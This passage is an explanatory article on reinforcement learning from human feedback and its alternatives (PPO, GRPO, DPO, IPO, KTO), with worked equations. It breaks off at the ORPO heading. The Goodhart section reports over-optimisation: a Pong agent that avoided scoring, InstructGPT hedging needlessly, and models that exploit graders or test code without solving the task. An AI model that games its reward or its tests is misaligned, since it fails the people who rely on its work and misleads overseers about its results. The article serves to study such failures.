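# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its alternatives: when preference-based fine-tuning works and when it over-optimises

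## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its usual form, people read two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, which lets it score any response. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF and related methods help turn a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Several newer methods drop the second model and train the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons.

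The method relies on people's comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these comparisons as a proxy for such a formula. A model trained on a proxy can earn higher scores while its answers get worse.

### Continuing text and answering questions

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and sampling from those probabilities produces text. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions.

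The likely continuation of a prompt is not always an answer to it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's largest pretrained model of 2020, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests, as though the prompt came from a list of writing exercises. Given a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. GPT-3 therefore already had much of the ability, but it did not reliably treat a prompt as a request.

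In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model further to imitate them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out two weaknesses of this method. It does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example in the set, including the poor ones.

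### Why people compare

SFT also requires someone to write the good response, and judging is often easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert compares two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks whether it is easier to write a good example or to choose between a good one and a bad one. Many people who couldn't write either poem could still say which they prefer.

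One reason to ask raters to compare responses, rather than give each a mark out of ten, is that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It is less clear whether comparisons also make better training data. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on numerical scores, but neither had a consistent advantage on Atari video games. A program supplied the feedback in both tests, so the results concern how well reward models learn from each kind of feedback, not how reliable human raters are.

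"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, is usually treated as the start of modern RLHF. Raters watched two clips of a game or a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained to maximise the model's scores. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model's scores provided the feedback on the rest.

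Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summarising Reddit posts. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%.

### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarising text to following instructions in general. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and their procedure became the classic RLHF pipeline. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

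1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. On about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, meaning two responses to one prompt with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. It was a fine-tuned language model whose last layer they had replaced, so that it put out a single number in place of text.
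3. Reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to raise the scores. A penalty discouraged the policy from straying far from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference policy.

Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the SFT models.

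Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including SFT. A better measure of what the preference stages add is the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time.

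Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the people who graded it. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured the model at about the same rate. However, both groups came from the same hiring firms, and the researchers acknowledge that the preferences were those of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI wrote. The training also lowered performance on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text back in.

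### From choices to scores

A preference pair records only which response won. To get scores out of such records, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

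The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

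Training works backwards from the choices to the rewards. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the person in the example chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Lowering the average loss over thousands of pairs raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The pairs where the reward model's prediction was most wrong have the largest effect.

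The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability as rewards of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. For InstructGPT, the researchers shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also does not account for raters who want different things. A 73% preference for A may mean that every rater mildly prefers A, or that 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Both cases produce the same reward gap, so a policy trained to maximise the reward will favour A in both. This matters in practice because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time (the match with the worked example is a coincidence), and most comparisons had a single labeller. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had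 trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the reward gap is large, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button through inattention, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

### Judges other than people

Another language model can take the person's place in choosing between the two responses in a preference pair, and the resulting pairs go through the same pipeline. Developers often give this AI judge written principles to apply, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known case. People then contribute mainly by writing the principles and label far fewer responses themselves. AI judgements cost far less than human ones, but the trained model may inherit the judge's biases.

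A verifiable reward comes from a program's check rather than from preferences. The program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether code passes its tests, and the policy earns a reward if so. The language models Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 were trained partly in this way. The method only works where a program can check the result, which rules out tasks such as writing a letter of condolence. Developers therefore tend to combine verifiable rewards with preference training.

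### How far the policy moves

Whatever the source of the reward, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much a policy has changed in pursuit of it. For any response, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the trained policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the trained policy only gives responses from a set that the reference policy would draw from 1% of the time, and their relative odds are unchanged, each of those responses has become 100 times more likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

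The pipeline's third stage trains the policy to maximise average reward minus a penalty of β times this KL divergence, where the developers set β. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response. They say it also keeps responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are more reliable.

There is a way to pursue a reward without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The usual formula for how far this moves the distribution of responses is

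KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With best-of-n sampling, KL divergence from the original model grows slowly, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to about 3.2 at n = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

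Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, which is usually the case for long responses but often not for one-word answers.

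### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is often paraphrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. Raising the score improves true quality at first, but past some point further gains in the score leave quality unchanged or make it worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

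Christiano and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2017. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same volley endlessly. InstructGPT shows a milder symptom. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote a paragraph on why nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their labelling instructions caused this, because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may have learned to treat hedging as a feature of good answers in general.

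Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure that improved in training. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on prompts it has never seen, but that reward is a flawed measure. The two problems can occur together, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons gives the policy more errors to exploit. A model can also overfit by one measure while its responses improve by another. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, judged by how well they predicted held-out ones, yet human ratings of their responses kept improving with further passes.

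Overfitting and over-optimisation require different checks. Held-out prompts will expose overfitting, but an over-optimised policy will pass if the same reward model grades its responses. Detecting over-optimisation requires a judgement from outside the training signal, such as new human comparisons. Verifiable rewards need the same scrutiny because a test suite is also a proxy. Lambert describes models that exploit the grader or the test code without solving the task.

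## How PPO and DPO optimise the same objective

With the KL penalty in the pipeline's third stage, the optimal policy can be derived with algebra. In theory, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) both aim for this policy. PPO works towards it by trial and error, while DPO uses the algebra to train the policy directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling.

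### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The goal is the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. Training averages this quantity over many prompts. The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's responses, so the two terms combine into one:

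E[ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that expression into the objective in place of r(y) leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

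The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and credit the result to earlier work.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
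|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the three weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Their sum is Z = 2.79, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.7 under the reference policy to 1.35, and the KL divergence is 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always gave C would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 1.61 nats. Its objective would therefore be 0.39, lower than the reference policy's 0.7.

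Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. Developers often set β much lower. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open-source reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarisation work, used β = 0.05. At that setting the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, so the exact solution would depend far more on the reward model than on the reference policy.

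Two of their runs with the smallest, one-billion-parameter model show that such a penalty can do little to restrain a policy. The policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy. At 0.05 points per nat, the penalty subtracted only 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward. They still scored higher on the penalised objective, so the optimisation succeeded, but GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries had no spaces between words.

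### PPO, one round at a time

Nobody can compute π\* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 possible responses of 48 tokens. Developers also cannot adjust the policy by following the gradient of the reward, because a response is a series of discrete choices and the reward does not vary smoothly with them. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by sampling responses and making the better ones more likely.

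Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When researchers apply it to a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

A round begins with a batch of prompts, 512 in Huang and colleagues' setup. The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score, which developers read at the end-of-text token. The reward model also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, but these are meaningless because training fitted only the score at the last token. A response without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a reward of −1, which also discouraged the policy from rambling.

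The KL penalty applies to every token. Each one costs

β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, the ratio is 3, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × ln 3, or about 0.055. A token the policy has made less likely receives a small bonus. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes this penalised reward, with β either fixed or adjusted during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The token penalty is positive on average, so longer responses tend to have a larger total penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) raises the concern that this could stop a model from learning to reason at length.

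One score for a whole response gives no indication of which tokens deserve the credit. PPO handles this with a second trained network, the value model, which predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. It usually starts as a copy of the reward model, and it learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that responses went on to earn. Suppose it predicts 1.0 before a certain token and 1.6 after it. The token improved the outlook by 0.6, less its KL cost. In general the change at token t is

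δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where r_t is the token's own reward (its KL cost with a minus sign, plus the reward model's score at the last token) and V is the value model's prediction. The advantage of a token, meaning how much better things turned out than predicted, adds in the later changes with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

A common choice for λ is 0.95. At λ = 0 the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong, while at λ = 1 it depends on the reward the response earned, which is accurate but noisy. Implementations then normalise the advantages across the batch so that they average zero.

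PPO now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. Sampling is expensive, so PPO uses each batch for several updates, four in the summarisation work. After the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of this with the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and it maximises

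min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds the ratio between two limits, typically 0.8 and 1.2 (ε = 0.2). Take a token with an advantage of 2. Once its ratio reaches 1.2, the expression stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. If other updates have dragged the ratio down to 0.5, the minimum picks the unclipped value of 1.0 over the clipped 1.6, and the update can still undo the damage.

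Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on the updates, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best-performing KL penalty on each update instead of clipping.

That penalty, like clipping, measured distance from the previous version of the policy. RLHF's KL penalty measures distance from the original reference policy. PPO needs it as well as clipping because clipping limits only the change within each batch. The summarisation runs went through about 2,000 batches, and many small permitted steps can add up to a very large move.

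All this requires four models in memory at once.

| Model | Job | Starting point | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | SFT model | Trained |
| Reference policy | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | SFT model, then trained on preference pairs | Frozen |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Usually the reward model | Trained |

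Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Efficient RLHF* that PPO needs more than three times the memory of SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated that PPO needs 220 gigabytes, while each of their processors had 80. Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, cut the figure to 68. LoRA allowed a further saving because switching off the added weights restores the reference policy, so one copy of the model can serve as both policies.

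### GRPO replaces the value model with a group average

The value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token and the value model has to make a prediction at every one. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments, and the advantage of each response is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

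A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the clipped update works as in PPO. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times and only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters out such groups for this reason.

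Subtracting the group average suits reward models trained on preference pairs, because their scores are meaningful only relative to other responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes on hard problems influence the policy much more. A lone right answer among 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for each right answer in a group where half are right.

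GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, with β = 0.04 in the original experiments. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That gain is measured against the model before GRPO training, so it does not show how GRPO compares with PPO.

Some later work, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum*, describes versions of GRPO without the penalty, to let the policy explore more freely. With β = 0, the formula for π\* no longer applies, and any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal, however far it has moved from the reference policy. This training uses PPO's clipped update but no longer shares an objective with DPO.

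### Deriving DPO

The formula for π\* turns a reward into the best policy for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the opposite direction. Solved for the reward, it is

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

This expresses the reward through the policy that would be optimal for it. Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for both rewards makes the two β log Z terms cancel:

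P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(π\*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π\*(B) / π_ref(B)) )

The three-response example confirms this. With β = 1, the log ratios of optimal to reference probability are −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without it, all three values are too low by 1.03, but the gaps between successive values are still 1.

DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π\* and fits it to the recorded choices, as one would fit a reward model:

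loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the standard pipeline, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. Researchers call this quantity the implicit reward, and the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it.

Leaving out β log Z loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy, provided the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

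The missing term, β log Z, also helps explain why PPO needs a value model. In the researchers' analysis, it acts as a baseline, a typical level of reward for the prompt. Subtracting it does not change which policy is best, but without a baseline the updates can be very noisy. PPO trains a value model to estimate the baseline, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of samples. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so any baseline for that prompt cancels out.

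### A worked preference pair

Long responses have tiny probabilities, so implementations work with their logarithms. Suppose β is 0.1 and one preference pair has the following log-probabilities.

| | Reference policy | Policy in training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −39 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The reference policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and training has reversed that. The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the implicit rewards imply a 60% probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response, and the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. At the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

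β determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. A prediction of 95% requires a margin of about 3, and with β = 0.1 that means changing the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's by 30. With β = 0.5 a change of 6 is enough.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.51 if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen one to −42 and the rejected one to −44. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses generally fell during DPO training.

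The gradient, which determines how each update changes the policy's parameters, is

∇loss = −β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. Here it is σ(−0.4), or 0.40. Had the margin been −0.4, it would have been 0.60, and for a pair with a margin of 3 it is only 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. The factor β scales the whole step. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the σ weighting, the model could degenerate.

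In practice DPO is much lighter than PPO. It needs the policy and the reference policy but no reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text during training. The loss takes about a dozen lines of code. The DPO paper uses β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. For public datasets whose original SFT model was not available, the reference policy was a model trained to imitate the chosen responses.

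### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A neural network has a limited number of parameters shared across all responses, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others. If the network cannot represent π\* exactly, PPO and DPO need not reach the same approximation. PPO reduces the KL divergence from π\*, measured over the policy's own responses, while DPO fits the choices recorded in a fixed set of response pairs.

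Huang and colleagues found a sign of this gap when they trained reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons in the same order. The DPO policies' implicit rewards predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and with four random seeds. They suggest that DPO is harder to fit because it has to shift the probabilities of many tokens, while a reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting only its last layer.

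The KL penalty also works differently during training. PPO penalises each sampled token that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does. DPO never samples, and its loss compares the policy with the reference policy only on stored responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO therefore enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training, which they say makes overfitting easier. The two methods can also perform differently despite sharing an objective. In a sentiment test with a known reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence.

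Both methods assume that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. This assumption can fail when raters want different things. Raheja and Pochhi point out that it also fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they sometimes do, because no set of rewards can produce that cycle. PPO and DPO may still reach the same policy in these cases, since both may fit the same mistaken reward, but that policy is no longer the best one for the people who supplied the comparisons.

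The last assumption is that the preference pairs cover the relevant responses. Return to the three-response example with β = 1, and suppose the dataset compares A with B many times but never includes C. The DPO loss then determines only the ratio of B's probability to A's, which is about 1.63. The loss is the same for the true optimum of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, for a policy that gives A 0.38, B 0.62 and never produces C, and for one that produces C 90% of the time and keeps the same ratio between A and B. PPO would sample C during training and the reward model would score it, but that score could be badly wrong because the reward model was trained only on comparisons of A and B.

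## What KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

DPO needs preference pairs, a frozen reference policy and usually an SFT stage beforehand. KTO replaces the pairs with single responses marked good or bad. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage and has no reference policy. SimPO keeps the SFT stage but drops the reference policy from the loss. IPO, a related method, has the same requirements as DPO and changes only the loss function.

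### IPO: a target for the margin

If every recorded comparison favours response A over response B, the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the record perfectly only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then never gives B, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, warn that this can easily happen with small samples. If 80% of people prefer A but only one person labels the pair, the record looks unanimous whichever response that person chose. They argue that a separate reward model offers some protection because in practice it underfits such data and its rewards stay finite. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

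Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss:

loss = ( log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2τ) )²

The setting τ has the same role as β. The loss is zero when the difference between the two log ratios equals 1/(2τ) and rises if the difference grows beyond that, whereas DPO's loss always falls as the difference grows. In the worked pair from the DPO section, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 1 and the rejected one's fell by 3, so the difference is 4. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training would increase the difference a little. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so training would reduce it.

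Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three or four possible responses. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO learned to always give that response at every value of τ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target may be too small to correct the reference policy's ranking. In the worked pair, the reference policy favoured the rejected response by 2 nats, so a policy that fits the τ = 0.5 target exactly still favours it by 1 nat. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, also lets each response's own probability move far from its reference value.

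### KTO: one response at a time

Chatbot users may rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rarely see two answers to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the KTO loss for these single ratings, which they describe as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences.

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes, such as monetary gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than equal gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median participant in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments.

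KTO applies a similar value function to a response's log ratio, r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with a reference point z:

loss for a good response = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for a bad response = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The sigmoid replaces Kahneman and Tversky's original power function, which made training numerically unstable.

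The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses. A good response therefore lowers the loss only to the extent that its log ratio exceeds that average. DPO instead compares the chosen response with a single rejected one.

The worked pair can serve as two separate examples, with log ratios of +1 and −3. If β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and z is also 1, the good response has a loss of 0.5, the same as before training, because its log ratio has risen no more than the average. The bad response is 4 nats below the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.4), or 0.40. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the policy bluntly raises a good response's probability, the KL divergence rises too and cancels the progress, so the policy has to learn what in particular made the response good.

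Measuring z properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate, because people often picked them as especially good or bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's estimate is biased, and it requires an extra pass through the model. When the policy has already had SFT on the same good responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so developers can set z to 0.

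The S-shaped curve also limits the influence of extreme examples. With β = 0.1, a response marked good whose log ratio is 50 nats below z has about 1/38 of the influence of one at z, whereas a DPO pair that is wrong by the same amount has nearly the maximum influence. KTO's limit helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means the policy may never learn a correctly labelled example that is difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

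The psychology only loosely supports the method. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion, and the recommended weights slightly favour gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. Their experiments give better support for the S-shape. When they replaced it with DPO's log-sigmoid curve, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 11 points.

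### When to choose KTO

KTO is the natural choice when the feedback consists of separate good and bad marks, especially if one kind is much more common. The weights can then make up for the imbalance. Where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. With one good example for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They tested this by discarding 90% of the good examples from a dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remainder still did better than one trained with DPO on all of it. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, cites the same robustness to imbalance. For a task such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most, the ratio may work better below 1.

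Developers can also use KTO on preference pairs by marking every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. This loses information, because the chosen response may be only the better of two poor ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind these labels naive, though they used it in most of their experiments. They expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise.

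Part of Ethayarajh and colleagues' argument for KTO concerns raters who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reference policy gives B twice as often as A, and β is 1. DPO's optimum multiplies A's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which moves the ratio of A to B from 1:2 to 3:4, so the policy still gives B more often although most raters prefer A. KTO with equal weights would keep raising A relative to B. The example depends heavily on β. At the more typical 0.1, DPO would multiply A's odds by about 58, so B would stay ahead only if the reference policy gave it more than about 58 times as often as A. The probabilities of long responses can easily differ by that much. Siding with the majority is also not always desirable, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it conflicts with many theories of fairness.

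Apart from the two weights, KTO needs a value for β and a learning rate, which controls the size of each update. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests β = 0.1 in most cases, a lower value if the model has already trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 if it is already a capable assistant. The best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, so settings tuned for DPO may not work for KTO.

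### ORPO: a penalty during imitation

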